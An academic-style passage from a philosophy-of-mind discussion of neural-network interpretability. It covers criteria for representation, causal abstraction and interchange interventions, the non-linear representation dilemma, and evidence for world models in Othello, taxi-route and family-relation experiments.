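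Yetman's conditions need to restrict which interventions count. In one of his examples, researchers at the AI company Anthropic fixed a feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its original value. The model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then brought up the bridge unprompted and even claimed to be it. Yetman thinks this feature appears to satisfy all four conditions. But the misleading feature in Pythia-70m also had a strong effect when experimenters set its value, even though it had no such role in ordinary agreement. Because the bridge experiment only shows what the feature can do at an extreme value, we would need further evidence that it plays a similar role at normal values.

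Yetman also rejects Harding's practice of defining representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets between any two points in the city, and he thinks it would explain much less if we could call it a map only for one particular trip. The experiments on grammatical number partly support each of them. Schiffman's direction affected many verbs in open-ended text, which fits Yetman's view. But Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that Pythia-70m uses to produce plural verbs only when other words come between the subject and the verb. We seem to need to test each representation to find out how general it is.

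### Does misrepresentation belong among the criteria?

Harding links correct representation to success and misrepresentation to failure, but Yetman points out that the outcome also depends on how the system uses the representation. Someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, while a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who never leaves them. Yetman therefore requires robust behaviour rather than success, and leaves misrepresentation out of his account.

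These examples count against Harding's test more than her criterion. The criterion requires only that an activation could misrepresent something, and both maps could. Under the test, an activation misrepresents something exactly when correcting it improves the output. If the driver never leaves the highways, correcting the side streets on the map doesn't improve the driving, so the test would miss those errors.

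The reversed compass is a less convincing comparison for a neural network, because the driver didn't give the map its meaning, whereas training shapes a network's encoder and decoder together. If the decoder always treated positive values of x as "verb", it would be more natural to say that they mean *verb* than that the decoder reads them backwards. The always-wrong detector, whose silence reliably leads an animal to a fly, supports the same conclusion.

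Yetman is at least right that failure doesn't always involve misrepresentation, as errors in real models show. After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70m gave "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" only 0.00005. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that such errors are common with improbable verbs but don't occur with probable ones. The model computes the probabilities of all these verbs from the same final activation, so it probably represented "dogs" correctly as plural but failed to apply this to a rare verb.

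Harding's test could give the wrong answer here. Pushing the activation further towards "plural" might well make "shoot" more likely than "shoots", and the original activation would then count as a misrepresentation. The same happens with "John danced three waltzes" in the two-number example. The probe already gives "noun" a probability of 0.88, but raising x from 1 to 2 increases this to 0.98 and improves the judgement from 0.95 to 0.99. Harding could accept that the activation misrepresents "waltzes" very slightly, since she allows for degrees. It would be simpler to require that the probes favour a false label before the correction.

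With that change, the test can help decide which property an activation represents, which Yetman's four conditions can't do. Suppose an activation responds to verbs and also to "waltzes" in the sentence about John. It carries information about whether a word is a verb, but also about whether it is *a verb or a noun that looks like one*, and it could meet all four conditions for either property. If it represents the second property, BERT's activation was correct. This is the disjunction problem again, and Yetman deliberately leaves open what determines content. If moving the activation to where it usually is for nouns corrects BERT's judgement, that is a reason to think the activation represents whether the word is a verb, and was therefore wrong.

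But it is a reason only relative to the task of judging grammar, which the researcher chose. BERT originally learned to fill in missing words. On Shea's theory, which ties content to outcomes that learning has stabilised, researchers would also have to show that mistaking "waltzes" for a verb makes BERT worse at filling in missing words.

Yetman also argues that knowledge is a kind of representation but can't be false. This doesn't show that the underlying state couldn't be false. Someone who knows that it is raining is in a state that could have occurred on a dry day as a mistaken belief.

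So misrepresentation seems more useful for deciding what an activation represents than for deciding whether it represents anything. It is also the criterion with the least evidence. In their main experiments, Schiffman and Solinsky and Pakhomov changed activations to make models choose the wrong verb. Testing the example of the waltzes would require the reverse, which is to take sentences that a model gets wrong, correct one label, and count how many of the errors disappear.

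## When a neural network carries out a given algorithm

The experiments on grammatical number each tested whether a network represents a single property. Researchers also make the larger claim that a network solves a task by going through the steps of a particular algorithm, with an inner state for the result of each step. If so, we can use the algorithm to explain what several states represent and how they work together. Researchers usually test this claim by changing the states and checking whether the network behaves as the algorithm would, but almost any network can pass this test without further restrictions.

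### Comparing two pairs

Psychologists study abstract thinking by showing two pairs of objects and asking whether both pairs have the same relation. The answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "different" if they match in only one. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at this task, but pigeons and other primates have not. Some researchers have argued that neural networks could never learn to do it in a general way.

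One obvious algorithm has three steps. Let the four objects be A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄, each either 0 or 1.

1. Set B₁ to 1 if A₁ = A₂, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if A₃ = A₄, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Answer "same" if B₁ = B₂, and "different" otherwise.

An electrical circuit could do this with three identical gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a small network, with weights chosen by hand, that does the same task. It takes the four numbers as a row x and computes

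h = ReLU(xW₁), k = ReLU(hW₂), y = ReLU(kW₃)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are

```
        1  −1   0   0           1  −1   1   0            1
W₁ =   −1   1   0   0    W₂ =   1  −1   1   0    W₃ =    1
        0   0   1  −1          −1   1   0   1           −0.99
        0   0  −1   1          −1   1   0   1           −0.99
```

We read an output of 0 as "same" and anything above 0 as "different". The first two values in h depend only on the first pair, and the other two only on the second. For a matching pair both values are 0. For a mismatched pair one of them is 1, and which one it is depends on which object has the larger number. If d₁ and d₂ are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs, the whole network computes

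y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂)

The last two weights have to be negative. If they were positive, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, which we would read as "different". The network would work without these weights when every object is 0 or 1, but it needs them if objects can differ by varying amounts. With differences of 1 and 0.5, for example, |d₁ − d₂| alone is 0.5, which we would wrongly read as "different", but subtracting 0.99 × 1.5 makes the total negative and the output 0.

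### Exchanging hidden values

In the input (1, 1, 1, 0), only the first pair matches. The hidden values h are (0, 0, 1, 0) and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or "different". If we keep this input but replace the last two hidden values with (0, 0), the values the network produces for a matching pair, the output becomes 0, or "same". Researchers call this replacement an interchange intervention, or exchange for short. The algorithm's output also changes to "same" if we keep A₁ to A₄ fixed and change B₂ from 0 to 1. The table gives other exchanges.

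| Input | Hidden values for the second pair | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0), unchanged | 0.01 | Different |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0), from a matching pair | 0 | Same |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1), from the pair 0, 1 | 0.01 | Different |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0), unchanged | 0 | Same |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0), from a matching pair | 0.01 | Different |

The last row rules out the possibility, left open by the second row, that the values (0, 0) are simply an instruction to answer "same". In the last row the first pair doesn't match, and the same values change the answer to "different". Their effect depends on the first pair, just as it should if they carry information about whether the second pair matches. The hidden values also carry information the network doesn't use. They differ for the pairs 1, 0 and 0, 1, but the third row shows that swapping one set of values for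 the other doesn't change the answer. So it is reasonable to say that the two values together represent whether the second pair matches, and not which object has the larger number. Neither value could do this alone, since each is 0 for matching pairs and for one kind of mismatched pair.

This assumes that we already know what the inputs stand for. If A₃ and A₄ stand for facial expressions, the hidden values represent whether two faces have the same expression, but nothing in the weights makes those values about faces.

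### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction generalises this comparison. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. We need a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a map ω from changes to the network to changes to the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if τ and ω between them cover all the states and changes of H, and

τ(L run with change i) = H run with change ω(i)

for every permitted change i. So it makes no difference whether we change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change first and run the algorithm. In the example, τ assigns the first two hidden values to B₁ and the other two to B₂, setting each B to 1 if its two values are equal. It ignores the values in k, which correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

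The map can't cover every change we could make. If we set both hidden values for the second pair to 1, they are equal, so the rule gives B₂ = 1. But if the first pair matches, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "different". No input produces that combination, so the usual definition, which allows only values that some input produces, excludes it.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the share of exchanges after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger hand-made network that compares triangles, squares and pentagons. It has 81 possible inputs, so there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 ways to combine one input with another input's hidden values for one pair. Geiger and colleagues checked in code that the network matches the algorithm every time.

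### Why trained networks need new coordinates

Networks that learn from examples don't usually keep each result in its own group of neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the pair task and found no grouping of its neurons that matched the algorithm. They found a match after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the same activations with different axes.

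An invented example with two neurons shows why this helps. Let p be 1 if the first pair matches and q be 1 if the second pair matches, and suppose the neurons' values are

u = (p − q)/√2 and v = (p + q)/√2

Take an input for which p = 1 and q = 0, so that u and v are both 0.71, and another for which p = 0 and q = 1, so that u is −0.71 and v is 0.71. If we copy u from the second input into the first, both judgements change. If we copy v, nothing changes. No exchange of a single neuron changes only the judgement about the second pair. But we can change only that judgement by calculating p and q from u and v, using q = (v − u)/√2 for q, then setting q to 1 and converting back to u and v. This sets u to 0 and v to 1.41, so changing one variable in the algorithm means changing both neurons.

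The vehicle for the judgement about the second pair is then a direction in activation space, or a set of states that share a position along that direction. Shea suggested in 2007 that the vehicles in trained networks are sets of states rather than neurons.

Researchers don't know the right rotation in advance, so they start with a random one and train it until exchanging activations between runs makes the network give the algorithm's answers. A good match is therefore partly a product of the search, and the more kinds of map the search can try, the weaker the match is as evidence about the network.

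### From rocks to neural networks

Philosophers raised this problem long before neural networks became widespread. Suppose a program goes through the states X, Y, X, while a rock in the sun warms from 20°C to 21°C and then 22°C. If we let 20°C and 22°C both stand for X, and 21°C for Y, the rock has run the program. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used arguments of this kind to show that, on a simple account of computation, nearly everything carries out nearly any computation. This is the same problem Newman raised for structure, because a match is guaranteed if the mapping can be chosen freely.

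David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a real computer must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it never received. He required the system to have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those in the program. The rock doesn't meet this requirement. Causal abstraction makes the requirement precise, so it might seem to settle whether a network carries out a given algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues give a circuit that casts doubt on this. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another part, D₂, works out the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D₂. No other part of the circuit depends on D₁. Yet we can recode the circuit's states as those of the three-step algorithm, by letting B₁ be D₁ and letting B₂ be 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal. To imitate a change to B₁, we then have to set D₁ and also replace the rule that determines D₂. These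 operations are awkward, but they let us control the circuit perfectly in the algorithm's terms, so on the definition above it carries out the three steps, though many people would say that it plainly skips them.

### The theorem of Sutter and colleagues

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. If there is no restriction on how we recode each layer's activations, except that the recoding must be reversible, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

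1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The algorithm fits inside the network. There is a neuron for each of its variables, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
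5. The network solves the task.

In outline, the proof works because an activation that differs for every input identifies that input. A complicated enough recoding can therefore recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and give each its own coordinate. The spare coordinate keeps whatever else later steps need. When someone exchanges one of these variables, the recoding runs in reverse and picks an activation that leads to the output the algorithm would have given. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

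All of the assumptions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second is almost certain to hold for an untrained transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in principle, but the paper cites evidence that language models can produce nearly all of their possible outputs in practice.

A theorem that maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues also trained three kinds: maps that use the neurons as they are, linear maps that are rotations, and non-linear maps made from small reversible networks. On the pair task, the non-linear maps matched the three-step algorithm almost perfectly at all three layers. The linear maps matched it much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which on its own might have suggested that the separate judgements about each pair fade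 as the network combines them. The non-linear maps even got more than 80% of exchanges right in a network with random weights.

The other task was to name the person who receives something, as in Schiffman's sentences about Mary and John. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver's name came first or second at the start of the sentence. The models were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger ones learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly in untrained models of every size.

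These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But a test can easily detect an untrained network by exchanging an input's hidden values with its own. Because the recoding is reversible, this leaves the activation unchanged, so if the network normally gets that input wrong, it will still get it wrong, whatever the map. A network that can't do the task can therefore score 100% only on a test that omits such exchanges. Including them rules out networks that don't behave like the algorithm at all, but it doesn't help us choose between two algorithms that give the same answers.

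### Allowing only linear maps

The most common response is to allow only linear maps. This excludes the circuit that skips steps, because its D₂ is 1 when both pairs match or neither does, and no weighted sum of the two separate judgements can express that.

Linear maps also gave more plausible results in the experiments. During training, the largest Pythia model began to learn the sentence task after about 3,000 steps, and the match under a linear map improved roughly in line with the model's performance. Under the best non-linear maps, the match was almost perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that the model encodes the variable linearly, but that they can't give a formal reason. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have been doing a little of the task themselves.

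We can expect linear encoding because each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, and can therefore read off any direction. But a network with several layers can also use information that no weighted sum reveals. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction encoded the symbol and whose length encoded its position in the sequence, then added these vectors together. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss this. Geiger and colleagues know of no large pretrained language model in which a variable of an algorithm needs a non-linear map, although some features, such as the days of the week, take up more than one dimension. So linearity seems to be a good working assumption about language models, but not a good way to define carrying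 out an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues use the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the choice between missing some encodings and accepting nearly any algorithm.

### Asking for content first

Another response is that a system computes only if its states already represent something. Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation", and Shagrir made a similar proposal about the gate that could compute either OR or AND. On this view, if the circuit that skips steps has no state that represents whether the second pair matches, it doesn't carry out the three-step algorithm, however we recode it.

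Assigning meanings to the states isn't enough, because we can do that for any recoding. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, develop a formal scheme in which positions in a network's vectors stand for properties and its operations transform those properties. They separate this from the question of what makes a state represent anything. The response depends on an answer to that question that doesn't rely on the algorithm.

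It is difficult to determine what states in the middle of a network represent without first assuming which algorithm the network carries out. Geiger and colleagues argue that B₂ meets Harding's three criteria because of its place in the algorithm, and that a network's states inherit their content from the variable they correspond to. If so, we can't use the content to decide which algorithm the network carries out. Shea's theory faces a version of the same problem, because it assigns content partly according to which algorithm explains how the system performs its task. But his requirement that a relation hold for a single reason excludes a recoding that works like a list of serial numbers.

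Richmond (2022), in *How Computation Explains*, would not look for such a foundation. He asks how the idea of computation helps scientists rather than what computation is, much as he does with representation. But scientists would still have the practical problem of choosing among maps that all give perfect control.

### Predicting what happens next

Geiger and colleagues accept the surprising consequence that a network carries out every algorithm that matches it under some recoding, but they deny that all such statements are explanatory. An explanation should also help us predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after more training.

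Suppose a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces correctly, and we think she uses the three-step algorithm. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to compare pairs of arrows correctly, because she already knows how to make the comparison. A child who had learned each combination of shapes and faces separately would have to learn the combinations of arrows too. There is some evidence that this kind of prediction works for language models. In a 2025 study, Jing Huang and colleagues found that using linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables helped them predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. The idea is that a model that can decide whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two others should also be able to do so in Turkish lira, provided it applies the same algorithm.

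The non-linear maps do badly on a test like this. When Sutter and colleagues trained one on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it matched the algorithm poorly. The map had presumably learned something about the names in its training sentences rather than how the model keeps track of who gave what to whom.

I think this is the best of the three responses, though it is a matter of degree. The same kind of map did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the verdict depends on how different the new cases are. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the map may have had too few examples to learn from. The circuit that skips steps gives the right answer for all sixteen inputs, just as the three-step circuit does. Their performance could differ only with a new kind of object or further learning, and we can't work out how either would cope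 from the circuits as described.

### Preferring a slightly wrong algorithm

If an algorithm matches a network perfectly, the network can never make a mistake in carrying it out. A trained network might instead compare triangles, squares and pentagons correctly except when the second pair is a square followed by a pentagon, which puts it in the state it normally has for a matching pair. Nine different first pairs can come before this one, so the network gives the wrong answer for 9 of the 81 inputs. The three-step algorithm describes the network correctly for the other 72, or 89%.

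Whether the network has misrepresented the square and the pentagon as the same shape, and answers wrongly for that reason, depends on which algorithm we use to describe it. An algorithm that sets B₂ to 1 if the second pair matches *or is a square followed by a pentagon* fits all 81 inputs, and under that algorithm the state is correct. This is the disjunction problem again, with an algorithm in place of a cause. If we always choose the algorithm that fits best, we will add an exception for every error. To say that the network misrepresents anything, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it is less accurate.

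Geiger and colleagues suggest two grounds for this preference. Simpler algorithms may be better guides to behaviour in general, and the larger system may treat the wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them. The first ground seems too weak here, because both algorithms make the same predictions about circles and stars, and the complicated one makes better predictions about squares and pentagons. But if training continues to reward correct comparisons, the exception should disappear while the rest of the comparison survives, and only the simpler algorithm describes that outcome.

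This ground depends on what the training rewards, which exchanges can't reveal. Two identical networks could be trained for different purposes, one to compare shapes and the other to treat a square followed by a pentagon as a match. The same state would be a mistake in the first and correct in the second, although every exchange would have the same result in both.

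## Whether a network trained on game moves represents the board

The network that compared pairs of objects received those objects as input. It is harder to tell whether a network represents something that never appears in its input. The best-known example is a network that receives only lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers disagree about whether it represents the board.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

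Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the current colours, which determine the legal moves.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained small transformers to continue such lists. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square that starts empty. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all. One network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. The first network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained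 network.

The experimenters then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong at the best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The non-linear probes did much better, which suggested that the networks encoded the board in a complicated way.

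To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They then took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. If the altered board allows B, C and D but the network still predicts A, B and C, there are two errors, A and D. The average over 1,000 cases was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the altered board, the average was 0.06 instead of 2.59.

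### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). In their tests, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, but only 75% with black and white.

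Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then m = c × t is 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and

c = m × t

A linear probe can compute a weighted sum of m and t, but it can't multiply them. The same problem arose with the two cells, where no weighted sum could detect that exactly one was firing. About half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colours would be right about 73% of the time, close to the score for black and white.

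With the right labels, changing the encoded board is also simple. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, and the average number of errors was 0.10. Adding the vector for "empty" to erase a disc gave an average of 0.02. These results help answer a doubt about the earlier experiment, in which a non-linear probe guided the changes and might have done some of the computation itself. The moves that become legal when a disc changes sides depend on the rest of the board in that game. A fixed vector contains no information about this, so the network must have combined the change with what it had already encoded.

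A probe's failure may only show that the researcher chose labels that don't match the network's own. A high score doesn't show that the labels match either, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" to "black" and back, so the activations carry the same information under both descriptions. In Othello, there are reasons to prefer "mine" and "yours" that don't depend on what the researcher finds natural. The same rule decides legality for both players if it uses those labels, and a fixed vector for "black" would have to reverse its effect every turn. Nanda and colleagues suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer, which seems too pessimistic for this case.

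The information a network encodes about the board doesn't always affect the moves it predicts. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could recover the board from the first layer of a one-layer network about as accurately as from the first layers of deeper ones. But changing the board encoded in the one-layer network didn't change its predictions to match, while four layers were enough for the change to work. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

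### A board or many local rules?

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that the network works out the board using many independent rules, each covering a few squares. One rule is that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be "yours". This rule goes wrong if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the error. The report also found that the encoded state of a square often shifts back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if such rules were overriding one another.

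The network also seems to select moves using local rules. A move is legal if at least one line from an empty square contains one or more "yours" squares followed by a "mine" square. A line of n squares has (n − 1)(n − 2) possible patterns of this kind, so the board has 1,036 in total, with 16 × 42 = 672 in the rows and columns and 364 in the diagonals. Single neurons in three of the layers detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Turning off such a neuron usually lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5%.

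This second finding is not really evidence against the network representing the board. Together, the 1,036 patterns are the rule about legal moves, rather than a rough substitute for it. They also describe squares as "mine", "yours" or empty, so the neurons that detect them need the state of the board as input. A reader of the report pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks.

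The first finding is more of a challenge, because it shows that the network doesn't keep a board and update it after each move, as a person would. It could hardly do so, since a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. But what the network works out by a patchwork of rules still represents the board if later layers use it that way, and the experiments with fixed vectors suggest that they do. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes the network as working out the board first and then the moves.

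That order doesn't always hold. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, all the legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a simpler method may be enough. Even so, changing the encoded board late in the game changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, and only some of them use the whole board.

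### Could the network be a look-up table?

Someone who doubts that networks represent anything could say that they have memorised their training data. Such a network would work like a look-up table, retrieving the output stored for each input instead of working it out. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares language models, on this view, to "Blockhead", a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which seems intelligent because it has stored a suitable reply to everything.

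Yetman argues against this picture in *Representation in large language models*. A table returns only what someone put into it, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give 13 × 12. Some networks succeed with new inputs, so they can't be using tables, and Yetman thinks representation is the only serious alternative explanation. One example is an Othello network that Li and colleagues trained without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On test games that included this opening, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

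This does rule out a table of move sequences. The network's size also suggests that it doesn't store one, since it has 25 million parameters and 20 million games contain up to 1.2 billion moves. Yetman also says that the network had never seen many of the board positions, but this doesn't follow, because different sequences can lead to the same board. Li and colleagues note that some positions in the test may have occurred in training. The boards that no legal game could produce are better evidence, because no list of moves in the training data leads to them.

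A more flexible table groups similar inputs. In Yetman's example, a translator that has learned "kitten" but not "kitty" could match the two by their shared pairs of letters and give the French *chaton* for both. Yetman replies that such a system compares its input with stored representations of features, so it is not an alternative to representation. That may be right, but the features could be very simple. The rule about A4 could work like this, and a network made only of such rules might represent which squares the players had used without representing the board. The look-up-table argument gives a reason to think that the Othello network represents something, but the experiments that changed the activations are needed to show that it represents the board.

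### Testing for a coherent map

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, concludes that there is some evidence for world models in networks trained on narrow domains, but no strong evidence for them in large language models. She suggests asking which questions one should be able to answer using a world model. A representation of a board should at least be enough to tell whether two games have reached the same position.

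Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and point out that a network can make legal moves without keeping track of the state. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

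A better test uses longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both, which Vafa and colleagues call compression. If they lead to different states, it should allow different continuations, which they call distinction. Suppose the first sequence leads to state q₁ and the second to a different state q₂, and let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. Distinction recall is the share of B that the network allows after the first sequence but not after the second. Distinction precision starts from the shortest continuations that the network allows after the first sequence but not after the second, and is the share of them that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂.

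The main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan, written as lists of compass directions. One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some noise, and a third on random routes. All three predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time but scored much lower on the new tests.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
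| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

The experimenters tested the networks on a new task by forcing detours, sometimes replacing the chosen turn with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time. This fell to 66% when the experimenters replaced 1% of turns, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random routes still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced three quarters of the turns.

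Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to the two Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly whatever detours they forced. The one trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as they forced detours. They conclude that random data helps a network to recover the structure of a world. Another possible reason for the Othello result is that the network trained on random games had nearly 180 times as many games to learn from.

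The tests may also underestimate what a network has learned from expert games. They count a continuation as allowed only if the network gives each step more than a minimum probability. Champions avoid bad moves, so a network that predicts their play well will give some legal moves a very low probability. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need this threshold. The detour results are harder to dismiss because they show that the championship network can't continue a legal game once it becomes unusual.

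### Inside the taxi network

The network trained on random taxi routes could produce a bad route because its internal map is wrong or because it loses track of the taxi's location. To find out which, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network's activations. They estimated a direction in the activations for each intersection by averaging the activations there. Using these directions, they could identify the taxi's location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

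They also changed the activations to test whether the network would choose turns as if the taxi were somewhere else. They chose two intersections, each one turn from the destination but in different directions, then subtracted the vector for the taxi's real position and added the one for the other intersection. The network chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

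This shows that the network uses its position, but a map also has to include the streets. To test for these, the experimenters inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 77% of the streets. This evidence is more direct than the evidence about rats, because the experimenters set the position themselves and watched the network move along a street. But they didn't rewire the streets, which would have been the clearest test of whether the network relies on how the streets connect.

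Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the map is good but that the network sometimes gets the taxi's position wrong. The directions that represent the thousands of intersections overlap. On long routes far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can exceed it. Strengthening the true signal raised the share of entirely legal routes from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

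The study also shows that a network can fail the compression test even when its activations give the correct location. In all 146 pairs of routes checked, the activations correctly gave the intersection where both routes ended, although 94 of the pairs failed the test. The failures came later, during difficult continuations. This finding applies only to the network trained on random routes. In the one trained on shortest routes, only 13% of intersections met the 90% standard, so its map does seem poor.

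### Shared positions and pairwise links

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines why predicting the next step should produce a map at all. The study trained very small transformers on random walks across a grid. Each walk had to reach a certain point after 20 steps, and the networks received at most the first eight. One variant had two possible endpoints, and another had obstacles.

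Position and time are enough to predict the rest of a walk, but predicting only the next step requires less information. In the variant with obstacles, three different positions allow exactly the same next steps. In every variant, a linear probe could still recover the position after the first stage of processing. Activations at this stage were also very similar across the variants (similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97) and became more specialised in later layers. There are only 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences of eight steps, so a network might have memorised them all, yet these networks formed a shared code for position. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, predicted the walks equally well but didn't have such a distinct stage, so a network's success doesn't determine how it organises what it represents. These results show what one can read from the activations, but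 not whether the networks use that information.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested 11 existing language models with between 600 million and 70 billion parameters. They gave the models two facts and asked about a third. For example, they said that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol, then asked how Alice is related to Carol. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when the names were random strings of letters.

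The experimenters then replaced the activations for "Beth" with those for "Eve", taken from a text in which Eve was Daisy's daughter. If the activations for "Eve" had included that fact, the models should have given Daisy as her mother. Instead they answered as if Eve had Beth's place in the family, as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. The models must therefore encode a person's place in the family separately from her name.

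They found that the models mostly store pairwise links and combine them when a question requires it, rather than giving everyone a position in one overall layout. This resembles the map that Shea attributes to rats, which consists of links between cells for neighbouring places. Local links can support conclusions about the whole if the system combines them correctly, so the finding also suggests that we don't have to choose between one unified map and many local pieces.

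### What would count as misrepresenting the board?

When an experimenter changes the Othello network's encoding of a disc from "yours" to "mine", the network predicts moves that would be legal if the disc had really changed. It seems natural to call this misrepresentation, as it was with the monkeys whose neurons received a current, but the experimenter caused the error. To show that the network makes such errors by itself, researchers would need to find a game in which it predicts an illegal move because it has encoded a square wrongly.

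The network trained on random games makes an illegal prediction about once in 10,000 attempts. Researchers could apply Harding's test to these errors by finding a square where the probe and the real board disagree, correcting the activation, and checking whether the network stops predicting the illegal move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests studying these errors as a next step.

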